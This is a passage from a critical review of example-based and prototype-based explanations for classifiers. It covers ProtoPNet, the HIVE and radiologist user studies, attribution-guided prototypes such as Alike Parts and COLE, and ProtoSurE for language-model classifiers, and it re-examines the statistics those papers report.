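where $g$ is the gain on correct labels and $l$ is the loss on wrong ones. With $g=4.4$ and $l=8.7$, neighbours improve accuracy if $r$ is above about 0.66 and reduce it otherwise.

The classifier was right on only a third of the photographs in the experiment; another third were ordinary errors and the rest were adversarial examples. On the full collection of dog photographs, it is right about 77% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the answers for unaltered photographs to match that collection, people with neighbours did best, at 82.9%. They were the only group to beat the 81.1% scored by an automatic rule that accepts any label above a certain confidence. Most of the reversal comes from easy photographs with correct labels, which make up 71% of the collection. People accepted these labels 97.5% of the time with neighbours and 86.7% without.

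So the same answers can support either claim, that neighbours hurt or that they help. The reweighted figure assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rare, but they might become less careful. It also counts all mistakes equally. For a doctor, accepting a wrong diagnosis may be much worse than double-checking a correct one, and neighbours led people to accept wrong answers more often with dogs.

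It is harder to tell whether choosing examples for the input rather than for the whole class makes a difference. None of these experiments gave some people nearest neighbours and others prototypes for the same task. Håvardstun and colleagues used prototypes, but their data, participants and question all differed from those in the nearest-neighbour experiments.

Before each question, all of Nguyen and colleagues' participants, including the groups without explanations, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three training photographs of it. The photographs were chosen at random from those the classifier had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9. Stock and Cisse's confidence rule would select similar photographs as prototypes. The results therefore show what neighbours add for someone who has just seen typical examples, but not how much those examples had already helped.

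The studies also differed in whether the selected examples could contradict the model, which may explain more. Nguyen and colleagues took all three neighbours from the predicted class, so a neighbour could count against the predicted label only by looking different from the input. Chen and colleagues took neighbours from any class and showed where the model had been wrong about them. This would explain why neighbours made people accept more of the model's errors in the dog task but did much less harm in the income and biography tasks.

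I would not call this settled, though. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin deliberately looked for examples with different true labels, and their examples still did worse than feature attributions. Most of Chen and colleagues' own participants had graduate degrees, many were machine learning experts, and they had to think aloud, which may have made them look at the neighbours more carefully than most people would.

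### From neighbours to prototypes and criticisms

The best result for neighbours came from Chen and colleagues' experiment, but it is the least likely to carry over to prototypes because it depended on people seeing that the model had failed on similar cases. Prototypes are typical of their class, and a reasonably accurate model will usually be right about them. A person who checks a wrong prediction against a handful of prototypes would therefore see only cases the model got right. When the model was right about both neighbours in the experiment, people made the correct decision in only 9 of 33 cases.

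Criticisms are more promising in this respect, because a model may well be wrong more often on untypical examples. But the program would have to show the true label and the model's output for each criticism. Even then, a criticism that the model gets wrong would help people check a particular prediction only if the input resembled that criticism.

The harmful effect seems more likely to carry over, because a typical photograph of the wrong breed could also persuade someone who can't tell the two breeds apart to accept the wrong label. A typical photograph would usually resemble the input less than a near neighbour does, so it might mislead people less often, but it would also help them less to confirm a correct label.

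Good scores in forward simulation would not necessarily carry over either. If people can see the neighbours of a new input and the model's output for each, they can often predict the next output by copying, so their score depends mostly on how often the model gives neighbours the same output. People who study prototypes beforehand, as in Håvardstun and colleagues' experiment, have to form a general idea of the model and remember it. Their scores are a better measure of what they understood, and will probably be lower.

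Ford and Keane's results suggest that criticisms might help people check a model's readings of unfamiliar numerals. They think non-experts did badly with Kannada because they didn't know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. English readers know that a 2 with a loop at the bottom is still a 2, but someone who had seen only an average 2 might take it for an error. A looped 2 could qualify as a criticism. Ford and Keane recommend giving non-experts information about variation within a class. One way to do so is to show neighbours that also represent their class, as in the 2025 study of feature-guided neighbours. Nobody seems to have tried criticisms for this purpose. A fair test would give some people prototypes and criticisms of each Kannada numeral and others the same number of examples, all prototypes. It would also need plenty of wrong readings, along with correct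 readings of oddly written numerals, because people who learn that a numeral can vary may start to accept errors too.

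## Models that classify by comparison with prototypes

In most of those experiments, the classifier made its predictions without using the examples that people saw. One response is to change the classifier so that it compares its input with examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet, a neural network that compares regions of a photograph with prototypical parts from its training images. Unlike MMD-critic's examples, ProtoPNet's matches come from the model's own calculation, depend on the input and concern particular parts of the picture.

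### How ProtoPNet computes a prediction

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network from the 2010s, such as ResNet or VGG. This turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each of which contains a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototypical part is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the distance between the part and every cell, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score:

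$$g_j(x)=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $p_j$ is the prototypical part, $z$ runs over the 49 cells, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high if at least one cell is close to the part, and that cell's position shows roughly where the match is in the photograph.

The last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each class $k$:

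$$s_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,g_j(x)$$

The network predicts the class with the highest total. To classify 200 species of bird, Chen, Li and colleagues gave each species ten prototypical parts, so the network computes 2,000 similarity scores for every photograph. Each part begins with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies mostly on evidence for a species rather than evidence against the others.

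During training, the parts are lists of numbers that don't match any particular picture. To make them visible, Chen, Li and colleagues replace each one with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, then draw a box around the region of that photograph that matches it best. In their example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scores 6.499 for similarity to a part showing another red-bellied woodpecker's head, and its wing scores 4.392 for similarity to a part showing a wing.

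This design reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on birds than the same network without prototypical parts, and with VGG networks it was slightly more accurate. In a 2026 comparison in *ProDG*, a later version called ST-ProtoPNet was 2 to 9 points more accurate than ordinary networks on birds and 1 to 4 points less accurate on dog breeds.

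### A sum with two classes

The following numbers are invented. A small ProtoPNet distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes using two prototypical parts per class, with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Each part has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| Prototypical part | Squared distance to the nearest cell | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Kit fox, ears | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Kit fox, tail | 0.50 | 1.10 |
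| Red fox, ears | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Red fox, tail | 0.20 | 1.79 |

The total is 4.14 for "kit fox" and 2.48 for "red fox". ProtoPNet converts totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives "kit fox" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.66})$, or about 84%.

The table shows why the network predicted "kit fox" here, which a set of typical kit foxes could not show. The tail counted in favour of "red fox", but the ears outweighed it. If the score for the kit fox ears had been below 1.39, the network would have predicted "red fox". This explanation follows exactly from the network's own arithmetic, so there is no surrogate model whose fidelity needs checking.

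But the table does not show why the ears scored 3.04. They might match the prototypical ears in size, colour or fur texture, or the score might come from the sand behind both animals.

### What made the two patches similar?

A person can know that a prototypical part entered the calculation without being able to tell what made the similarity score high. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, lists three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decisions depend only on the prototypical parts, and those parts reflect meaningful and representative pieces of the data. The first two reasons are facts about the design, and they establish that the parts enter the calculation. The third depends on what the network learns, and even a meaningful piece of a bird can match another for reasons that nobody can see.

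Even the location of a match is only approximate. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) points out that each cell depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the box covers. In one example, a prototype's box surrounds the neck of a rusty blackbird, but in the photographs that match the prototype best, the area of highest similarity varies between the eyes, the beak and the neck.

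Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to find out what the similarity consists of. Their program makes five altered copies of a photograph. It shifts the colours in one, weakens their saturation in another, reduces the contrast in a third, smooths away fine texture in a fourth and bends the shapes along a wave in the fifth. It then measures how far each change lowers the similarity score:

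$$\phi_{ijk}=g_{jk}-\hat g_{ijk}$$

Here $g_{jk}$ is the similarity between part $j$ and photograph $k$, and $\hat g_{ijk}$ is the similarity after change $i$. If shifting the colours hardly affects the similarity, colour was not important for this match. A weighted average of these effects over all the training photographs shows what is generally important for matching the part.

Some prototypical parts scored high for reasons that are hard to guess from the pictures alone. One from a spotted catbird, a green bird, scored high on a photograph with quite different colours because both had a dotted pattern. Another part showed webbed red feet, but its score depended on the red and hardly at all on the webbing. A third seemed to show a red eye, but it also matched birds with black eyes because its score depended on the light and dark stripes around the eye. Four parts from the white pelican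 looked almost the same, yet one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on colour and one on texture.

These examples are good evidence that the pictures alone can mislead people. The evidence for the importance scores is weaker. Nauta and colleagues compared average scores from training photographs with those from test photographs, and say that a statistical test found no significant difference. But the p-values they give are far below 0.05, which would normally mean the difference was significant. The changes also overlap, since smoothing away texture can alter shapes a little.

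Nauta and colleagues did not test the scores on people, and they argue that users cannot know what matters to a network. That is a good reason not to ask users for their opinions of the scores, but researchers could still give them a task with a right answer. For example, participants could see a prototypical part, with or without its scores, and predict whether recolouring or warping a photograph would lower its similarity to the part more.

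### Similarity that people do not share

ProtoPNet's explanations can work without such help only if two patches look similar to a person exactly when the network scores them as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested both halves of this condition on bird images, without human participants.

In the first experiment, they added noise to photographs that was too faint for people to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They chose the noise so that a prototypical part would match a different place. In one case, a part that showed a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach with an even higher score. The network still classified the bird correctly. In a test on 200 photographs, the noise moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching parts in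 99.5% of cases with one network and 93% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

The second experiment matters more in practice, because nobody will come across noise like this by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs with strong JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Three ProtoPNets were 80% to 82% accurate when the test photographs of the same species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the uncompressed originals. The networks had learned to use the traces to identify species, but their explanations still showed matching pieces of birds. When the researchers randomly compressed photographs of every species during training, accuracy was 75% to 78% on both sets of test photographs.

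This resembles the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If that classifier had been a ProtoPNet, one of its prototypical parts for "wolf" might well have been a patch of snow, and a person could have noticed it. But a box around part of a bird cannot expose compression traces, because people see only the bird. A hospital that combines scans from several machines could easily have this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not reject such models, and they think flaws are easier to spot with birds than with medical images.

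### Can people use the matches?

The largest test with people, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), covered four methods and 950 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 50 in each of its 19 studies. Participants saw bird photographs with a classifier's predictions and explanations, but not the names of the species, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypical parts. ProtoTree arranges the parts in a decision tree and checks at each fork whether the photograph contains a certain part. The other two methods, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps.

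In the first task, participants saw one prediction at a time and judged whether it was correct. In the second, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Explanation | Accepted a right prediction | Accepted a wrong prediction | Picked the right one of four |
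|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

ProtoPNet's matches gave people some information about whether its predictions were correct. People accepted correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and picked the correct one of four about twice as often as they would by guessing. But they still accepted more than half of the incorrect predictions. With ProtoTree, people could hardly tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, even though they understood decision trees well enough to answer 86.5% of the practice questions about a simple one correctly.

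ProtoPNet's explanations were not consistently easier to understand than GradCAM's, even though they take part in the model's calculation and GradCAM produces its heatmaps for a classifier after training. People using ProtoPNet's explanations accepted wrong predictions 13.6 points less often, but they were 16.7 points worse at picking the right prediction out of four. Both differences are more than two standard errors. The methods also ran on different networks, so the comparison is not purely about explanations.

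The 54.5% probably overstates how well people would do across all of ProtoPNet's classifications, because Kim, Meister and colleagues did not run the four-way task on photographs that ProtoPNet had misclassified. When they ran the task for GradCAM on misclassified photographs, the score fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, about the rate expected from guessing.

Kim, Meister and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, which is practically no relationship. The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. They report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 and conclude that there is a gap between people's judgments of similarity and the network's. They seem to have expected a negative correlation if the two agreed, presumably because rank 1 was the best match. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are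 consistent with each correlation being calculated from only ten values, which is too few to show either agreement or a gap.

A full explanation of one ProtoPNet prediction contains ten prototypical parts with their source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim, Meister and colleagues left out most of this and showed participants the pairs of matching patches. The ProtoPNet studies still took people 13.6 minutes on average, twice as long as those with GradCAM. Showing all the numbers might not have improved the test, because people could then have predicted the network's output by arithmetic, without looking at the birds.

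Across the studies, people said they would give up the explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 points more accurate, depending on how much was at stake. ProtoPNet loses much less accuracy than that, so people valued explanations more than their scores when using them would justify.

### Guessing the class from its parts

People did far better in a 2023 study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, which reversed the task. Fifteen people saw prototypical parts and tried to identify which of ten classes they came from. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with 10% for random guessing.

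The classes were everyday things such as toasters, mosques and grand pianos, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues note that many of the boxes contained the entire object. So the 98% shows that people can recognise everyday objects, which, like a good score on an assignment task, is a result about the data. It does not conflict with the much lower scores in *HIVE*, where people had to judge predictions about similar-looking birds. ProtoTree did worse because its parts do not belong to particular classes. On the path to "snowmobile", for example, most of the parts looked more like pieces of an aeroplane.

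The same people also judged each part separately. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's parts and 20% of ProtoTree's struck everyone as useful for identifying the class. Several were patches of background, and others repeated one another. This happened even with very simple artificial pictures of cubes, cones and other solids. All of ProtoPNet's parts for one class focused on the background, although the network was highly accurate.

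Forward simulation that includes many of the network's wrong predictions is a better test of whether people understand the network. The two user studies of *ProtoTEx*, the 2022 classifier with built-in prototypes, have a suitable design. The classifier labels text as propaganda or not, and the studies collected 540 responses about 20 test texts. For each label, the classifier's predictions were correct on five texts and incorrect on five, so someone who always named the true label would match its output only half the time. The studies measured separately whether explanations helped people recognise propaganda and whether they helped people understand the classifier.

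ProtoTEx's prototypes are also lists of numbers, but unlike ProtoPNet, ProtoTEx does not replace them with real examples. It shows people the training text closest to each prototype, although the classifier compares the input with the prototype itself. The explanation is therefore less faithful when that text is further from the prototype.

### Radiologists and named attributes

Designers can tell people what the similarity consists of by choosing in advance which attributes the model compares. Proto-Caps, a network that assesses from a scan whether a lung nodule is malignant, has separate prototypes for attributes that radiologists already use, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its margin is. It finds the closest prototype for each attribute and computes its malignancy rating from these prototypes together. A radiologist who sees the prototype for "margin" therefore knows which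 feature to compare.

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested the network with six radiologists, four of whom had more than nine years of experience. Each assessed 36 nodules with help from the network, which gave the wrong malignancy rating for half of them. For 12 nodules they saw only this rating, for another 12 they also saw the network's attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and the prototypes.

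When the network was right, the radiologists did best with both scores and prototypes, but when it was wrong they did worst with both, and about equally well with scores alone or no explanation. They also tended to be more confident in wrong ratings that came with an explanation. So prototypes seem to have made the network more persuasive whether or not it was right, much as neighbours did in the experiment with dog breeds.

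This evidence is thin. Six people gave only 36 answers about wrong ratings under each condition, and the paper shows the results as box plots without significance tests. The nodules apparently also differed between conditions, so the ones shown with prototypes may have been harder. The radiologists worked from a single flat image instead of the three-dimensional scans they were used to, which may have made them more willing to follow the network.

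The network's published accuracy is 93%. At that rate, prototypes would reduce overall accuracy only if they lowered accuracy on wrong ratings by about 13 times as much as they raised it on correct ones. Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, though a missed cancer can be far worse than an unnecessary check.

Three of the six radiologists said the prototypes helped them judge malignancy, and five said the scores did. They liked the explanations partly because these reminded them of the criteria. But a radiologist can agree that two margins look alike and still accept a wrong diagnosis. The network also has no information about the nodule's position or the patient's history, and the prototypes don't show that this information is missing.

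### Generated prototypes for ordinary classifiers

Networks like ProtoPNet require special training, and *ProDG* (May 2026) belongs to a newer line of work that avoids this. It explains an existing classifier without changing its predictions. The values that the classifier computes just before its last layer usually mix several visual features. ProDG transforms these values with an orthogonal matrix $U$, chosen so that each new value responds to one feature as far as possible, and builds the reverse transformation into the last layer:

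$$W\,h(x)=(W\,U^{T})\,(U\,h(x))$$

Here $h(x)$ contains the original values and $W$ contains the weights of the last layer. Since $U^{T}U$ is the identity matrix, the output stays the same. An image generator then produces pictures that activate one new value strongly and the others weakly. These pictures serve as prototypes.

ProDG's classifier predicts from the new values and doesn't use the pictures. It never compares a photograph with them, so ProDG is not a prototype classifier in the way that ProtoPNet is. Whether a picture conveys what its value responds to again depends on how people understand the picture.

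In the user study, people were apparently right 73% of the time on ImageNet photographs when ProDG's explanations were built from randomly selected classes. The paper's text gives this figure for that test, but the table's caption refers to a different question. The paper also reports 57% and 59% for two rival methods, with spreads of 0.44 for ProDG and 0.50 and 0.15 for the rivals. It is hard to see how all three spreads could come from the same calculation, so the ranking is doubtful. The paper does not report how many people took part.

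Even if we accept the 73% accuracy, it is weak evidence that people understood the classifier, because pictures built from a random class usually look nothing like the photograph. The test would be harder if the alternative came from the class that the classifier most often confuses with the right one. Accuracy was lower on birds, where all the classes look alike.

People have therefore still needed help to understand prototypes, even when the model uses them in its calculation. The clearest evidence is from *HIVE*, where people saw the matches the network had used and still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions. But a suspicion is easier to check when the prototypes are part of the calculation. Someone who finds a patch of snow among ProtoPNet's parts for "wolf" can look up its weight and its score for a given photograph, and work out whether the prediction would have been different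 without it.

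## Adding feature attributions to examples: methods and computational tests

A feature attribution could help with matches that people can't interpret, because it scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Researchers have combined attributions with examples by marking the important features inside the examples, using attributions to choose the examples, or showing an attribution and an example side by side.

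*Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, an early paper, takes the side-by-side approach. Its method retrieves a similar case and adds a local logistic regression, a simple model of how each feature affects the prediction near the input. Users who see only the retrieved case may not know why it is relevant. Suppose a program predicts that a man is over the alcohol limit and shows him the case of a similar man who had drunk one more pint. The regression could show him how much the extra pint affects the prediction, and so how well the case supports it.

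In their position paper, Karolczak and Stefanowski also keep prototypes and feature attributions separate, but a person would look at the prototype first and the attribution later. If the attribution highlights glucose and the prototype's glucose level is very different from the patient's, an attentive person can notice the conflict. But she has to make the comparison herself, which is hard in a table with dozens of columns.

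### Marking the features that matter in both cases

Karolczak and Stefanowski have also developed a method that does this comparison automatically. They introduced it in *This part looks alike this* (2025) and extended it in *Alike Parts* (May 2026). It works on tables and starts from an input $x$ and its nearest prototype $p$. An attribution method such as SHAP scores every feature of both. The program then squares the scores and divides them by their total, so that they add up to 1:

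$$\hat\phi(h,x^l)=\frac{\phi(h,x^l)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\phi(h,x^k)^2}$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\phi(h,x^l)$ is the score of feature $l$, and $d$ is the number of features. Multiplying the input's share by the prototype's gives each feature a weight, and the program highlights the features whose weight is above average:

$$w^l=\hat\phi(h,x^l)\cdot\hat\phi(h,p^l),\qquad m^l=1\ \text{ if }\ w^l>\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}w^k$$

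The highlighted features are the "alike parts". In the following invented example, a model predicts diabetes for a patient, and positive scores count towards that prediction.

| Feature | Patient's score | Share | Prototype's score | Share | Weight | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | +6 | 0.72 | +5 | 0.25 | 0.180 | Yes |
| Age | +2 | 0.08 | +1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | No |
| Body mass index | +3 | 0.18 | −7 | 0.49 | 0.088 | Yes |
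| Blood pressure | +1 | 0.02 | +5 | 0.25 | 0.005 | No |

The average weight is 0.069, so the program highlights glucose and body mass index. Glucose is a sensible choice, but body mass index isn't, because it counted towards diabetes for the patient and against it for the prototype. Squaring removes the sign, so the program can't detect this difference.

The 2026 version makes the squaring optional. Without it, the products are 30, 2, −21 and 5, with an average of 4, and the program highlights glucose and blood pressure. The paper also describes two alternatives to multiplication, which subtract either the difference between the two shares or its square from 1. Either one would highlight age and blood pressure here, the patient's two least important features, because two small shares are always close to each other. Multiplication avoids this problem, and it gave the best results when Karolczak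 and Stefanowski compared the three formulas using one of their selection procedures.

Their worked example, about apple quality, does not follow from the formulas. It highlights size, sweetness and ripeness, with weights of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.51. Putting the published scores into the formulas instead gives weights of 0.013, 0.049 and 0.234. The average over all seven features is 0.042, so size is below average and should not be highlighted.

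The name "alike parts" could also mislead people, because the method compares the features' importance, not their values. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, it highlights glucose although the patient's level is 100 and the prototype's is 152, so a person who takes the highlighting to mean "these two are similar here" would be wrong. Features that are not highlighted can matter too. *Alike Parts* warns that removing them from a prototype could change the class the model gives it.

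### Diversifying the prototypes

The method also uses attributions to choose the prototypes. The usual procedure looks for a set $P$ that keeps the total distance from every training row to its nearest prototype small. Karolczak and Stefanowski add a second term:

$$f(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p_j\in P}\left(d(x_i,p_j)+\beta\sum_{l}w^l_{ij}\right)$$

Here $d(x_i,p_j)$ is the distance between row $i$ and prototype $j$, and $w^l_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $l$ for that pair. The user sets $\beta$, which determines how much the attributions count. When $\beta$ is zero, the procedure is the same as the original.

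The program minimises this sum, so a positive $\beta$ penalises a prototype for relying on the same features as the rows it represents. In the diabetes example, the weights add up to 0.274. Suppose a second candidate is equally close to the patient but has scores of 1, 7, 1 and 7, so that its prediction depends mainly on age and blood pressure. Its weights add up to 0.058, so the program selects it over the first. The set becomes more varied because prototypes that rely on unusual features get a smaller penalty. But this works against the highlighting, which needs prototypes that share the input's important features.

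The 2025 paper reports the opposite effect, that the important features of inputs and prototypes tended to become more alike as $\beta$ rose. The formula doesn't explain this, but the program may use a different sign, or the effect may have another cause.

To measure feature diversity, Karolczak and Stefanowski count how often the program highlights each feature across the test rows. On the apple data, the counts were more even with $\beta=2.5$ than with $\beta=0.5$. A good score means people who look at many predictions will see many different features highlighted. This is desirable only if the model uses many features. The classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow should get the worst possible score, because an accurate explanation would highlight the snow every time.

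In a case study on diabetes, the original procedure found a prototype whose only important feature in common with the patient was glucose. The new procedure found one that also shared age and family history. Karolczak and Stefanowski note that this fits medical knowledge, which makes the explanation plausible. But a model can rely on features that make no medical sense, and an explanation of such a model should look implausible.

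### Fidelity on six datasets

*Alike Parts* tests the new procedure on random forests trained on six public tabular datasets with 7 to 31 features. Two rows count as close if they often end up in the same leaf, or final branch, of the forest's decision trees. The table gives the surrogate fidelity of the nearest-prototype rule on test rows, in percent, first for the original procedure and then for the new one using the attribution methods Tree SHAP and Tree Interpreter. G-KM, SM-A and A-PETE are three prototype search methods. G-KM picks a fixed number per class, SM-A adds whichever prototype helps most, and A-PETE stops automatically.

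| Dataset | A-PETE | G-KM | SM-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 78.7 → 86.4 / 85.8 | 93.2 → 94.9 / 95.0 | 78.7 → 61.1 / 84.6 |
| Rain in Australia | 93.0 → 89.2 / 91.6 | 95.6 → 93.5 / 96.3 | 89.3 → 88.7 / 89.9 |
| Breast cancer | 100 → 96.5 / 100 | 100 → 100 / 100 | 100 → 85.1 / 95.6 |
| Diabetes | 90.3 → 86.4 / 89.6 | 90.9 → 95.5 / 91.6 | 88.3 → 94.8 / 83.1 |
| Passenger satisfaction | 96.2 → 96.2 / 93.3 | 95.2 → 95.2 / 95.2 | 94.2 → 85.6 / 85.6 |
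| Wine quality | 76.0 → 78.6 / 76.9 | 79.8 → 86.7 / 82.9 | 76.9 → 78.6 / 72.4 |

Of the 36 comparisons, fidelity rose in 15, fell in 15 and stayed the same in 6, with an average loss of 0.8 points. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe a "positive trend" with a p-value of about 0.068. A one-sided test on the better of the two attribution methods in each case gives a value close to that, but choosing the better method each time favours the new procedure. They also report results for the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test rows, which favours the new procedure because it has more settings to adjust. Adding attributions therefore seems to make no consistent difference to fidelity, which is close to the paper's more cautious claim that diversity need not reduce it.

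The 2025 paper had more impressive results, with improvements in all 18 comparisons, but it measured accuracy instead of fidelity, and its baseline was poor. On breast cancer, a problem with two classes, the original SM-A was right only 34.4% of the time, worse than guessing. In the 2026 paper, the same procedure agrees with the forest on 100% of the test rows, so much of the earlier improvement probably came from poorly tuned settings in the original procedures.

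High fidelity shows that the prototypes cover the data well enough for a program to reproduce the forest's outputs. The program does this using the leaves that the rows end up in. A person who sees only two rows of numbers doesn't have that information and might judge a different prototype to be the closest. Fidelity also can't show whether the method highlights the right features, because the nearest-prototype rule ignores the highlighting, and every number in the table would be the same if the features were highlighted at random.

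### Choosing neighbours that the model treats alike

Using attributions to choose examples is an older idea. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) fit a simple linear model around the input, as LIME would do eleven years later, to estimate how important each feature was there. They then used these estimates to pick cases that would better reflect the model.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare cases by what each feature contributes to the output. For a linear model with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, the contributions are

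$$c=(x_1w_1,\;x_2w_2,\;\dots,\;x_nw_n)$$

Suppose a model of this kind recognises wolves using a weight of 5 for snow and 0.5 for a dark coat. A new photograph has values of 0.9 for snow and 0.2 for coat. One training photograph has 0.2 for both, and another has 0.9 for snow and 1.0 for coat. If we compare the plain values, the photograph with little snow is slightly closer to the new one (a distance of 0.7 against 0.8). If we compare contributions, the snowy one is much closer (0.4 against 3.5), because the coat has such a small weight. The person would therefore see a snowy photograph of an animal with a different coat. This is a better guide to the model, although she would have to notice the snow herself.

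A neural network has no single set of weights like this, so Kenny and Keane's approach, COLE, estimates the contributions with attribution methods that trace the output back through the network. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) explain in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that most other methods compare activations, the values inside the network, without accounting for how much each value contributes to the predicted class.

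Kenny and Keane tested COLE by measuring how often a nearest-neighbour rule agreed with the model it was meant to explain, known as its surrogate fidelity. On seven tabular datasets, agreement with small networks averaged 91.1% when the rule used plain feature values, 93.3% with Nugent and Cunningham's older method, and 99.0% with the best version of COLE. In five tests on images, agreement rose from 84.9% with activations to 99.6% with COLE. The largest increase, from 70.5% to 98.4%, was for a network that used features from a much bigger one.

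These figures show that cases with similar contributions nearly always get the same output. Keane and colleagues consider this credible evidence that the method has captured how the network makes decisions. But for problems with more than two classes, COLE calculates the contributions to the class the network has already predicted, so they contain information about the answer. A program could score 100% by showing a random training case from the predicted class, which would explain very little. Kenny and Keane acknowledge that agreement does not show whether the cases make good explanations.

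For this test, Kenny and Keane also removed the training cases that the network had misclassified, to get a clean comparison of the methods. They report that including these cases lowered agreement but barely changed the ranking. The misclassified cases may be the most useful ones for a person who has to check predictions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on incomes and professions, people overruled wrong predictions mostly when they saw that the model had also been wrong about the neighbours.

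### Linking parts of pictures

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, choose similar training images and also mark parts of the photographs. An attribution method finds the most important region of the new photograph. The program then searches the 50 nearest training images for the region with the most similar values inside the network. It considers only regions that were also important for classifying their own image. In the version they recommend, a region must be at least a fifth as important as the most important one. The person sees a box in the new photograph and another in the training image.

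This looks like ProtoPNet's explanations, but it works with an ordinary image classifier and does not reduce its accuracy. Unlike ProtoPNet, the classifier does not use the comparison to make its prediction. In one example, a classifier labelled a zebra "fence", and the boxes linked the photo's blue background and grass to similar areas in training photos of fences. If the attribution is right, the classifier had learned to associate this scenery with fences. One could test this by changing the background.

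### Finding the relevant parts of sounds

Prototypes and criticisms can also have feature attributions. *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) selects both kinds of example for neural networks that classify breathing sounds as normal, crackling, wheezing, or crackling and wheezing. It selects them by how easily small changes to a recording make the network misclassify it, much as Stock and Cisse did with photographs. The recordings contain 6,898 breaths from 126 people.

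Chang and colleagues added an attention layer to find the relevant part of each recording. The layer learns how much each moment and pitch should count in the prediction. They then displayed only the parts with high attention. These parts contained the breaths in the normal and wheezing prototypes and in all the criticisms, but in the crackling prototype they contained the stretch without breathing. The researchers suggest this happened because the breath was too short.

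High attention in a silent stretch may also reflect a crackle nearby, because the network combines each moment with its surroundings before the attention layer. With the settings in the paper, one position can draw on about two seconds of a four-second recording. In that case, a doctor who saw only the marked part would look for the reason in the wrong place, even though the network does use the attention values in its calculation.

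The network was also not very accurate. The version used for this analysis recognised the four classes with an average success rate of 46.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its prototypes are recordings it classified correctly, so they may make it look more accurate than it is. The criticisms help correct this impression, particularly if doctors can see how the network labelled them.

### Sentence prototypes for language models

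Most of these methods predate the use of large language models as classifiers. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, which explains how such a model classifies a text. ProtoSurE trains a small surrogate to imitate the language model's answers. The surrogate uses sentences as its prototypical parts and compares each sentence in the text with them.

ProtoSurE, a surrogate model, splits the text into sentences and turns each into a list of numbers. Attributions from the language model help determine how much each word contributes to this list. ProtoSurE then calculates how similar each sentence is to every prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights for each class and adds up the results.

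| Sentence about | Closest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| The staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The breakfast | Food | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total is 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative". The example shows only the most important prototype for each sentence, but the real sum also includes the others. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes. More prototypes generally improved the results, but nobody could read thousands of them. As with ProtoTEx, a person sees the training text closest to each prototype, not the prototype itself.

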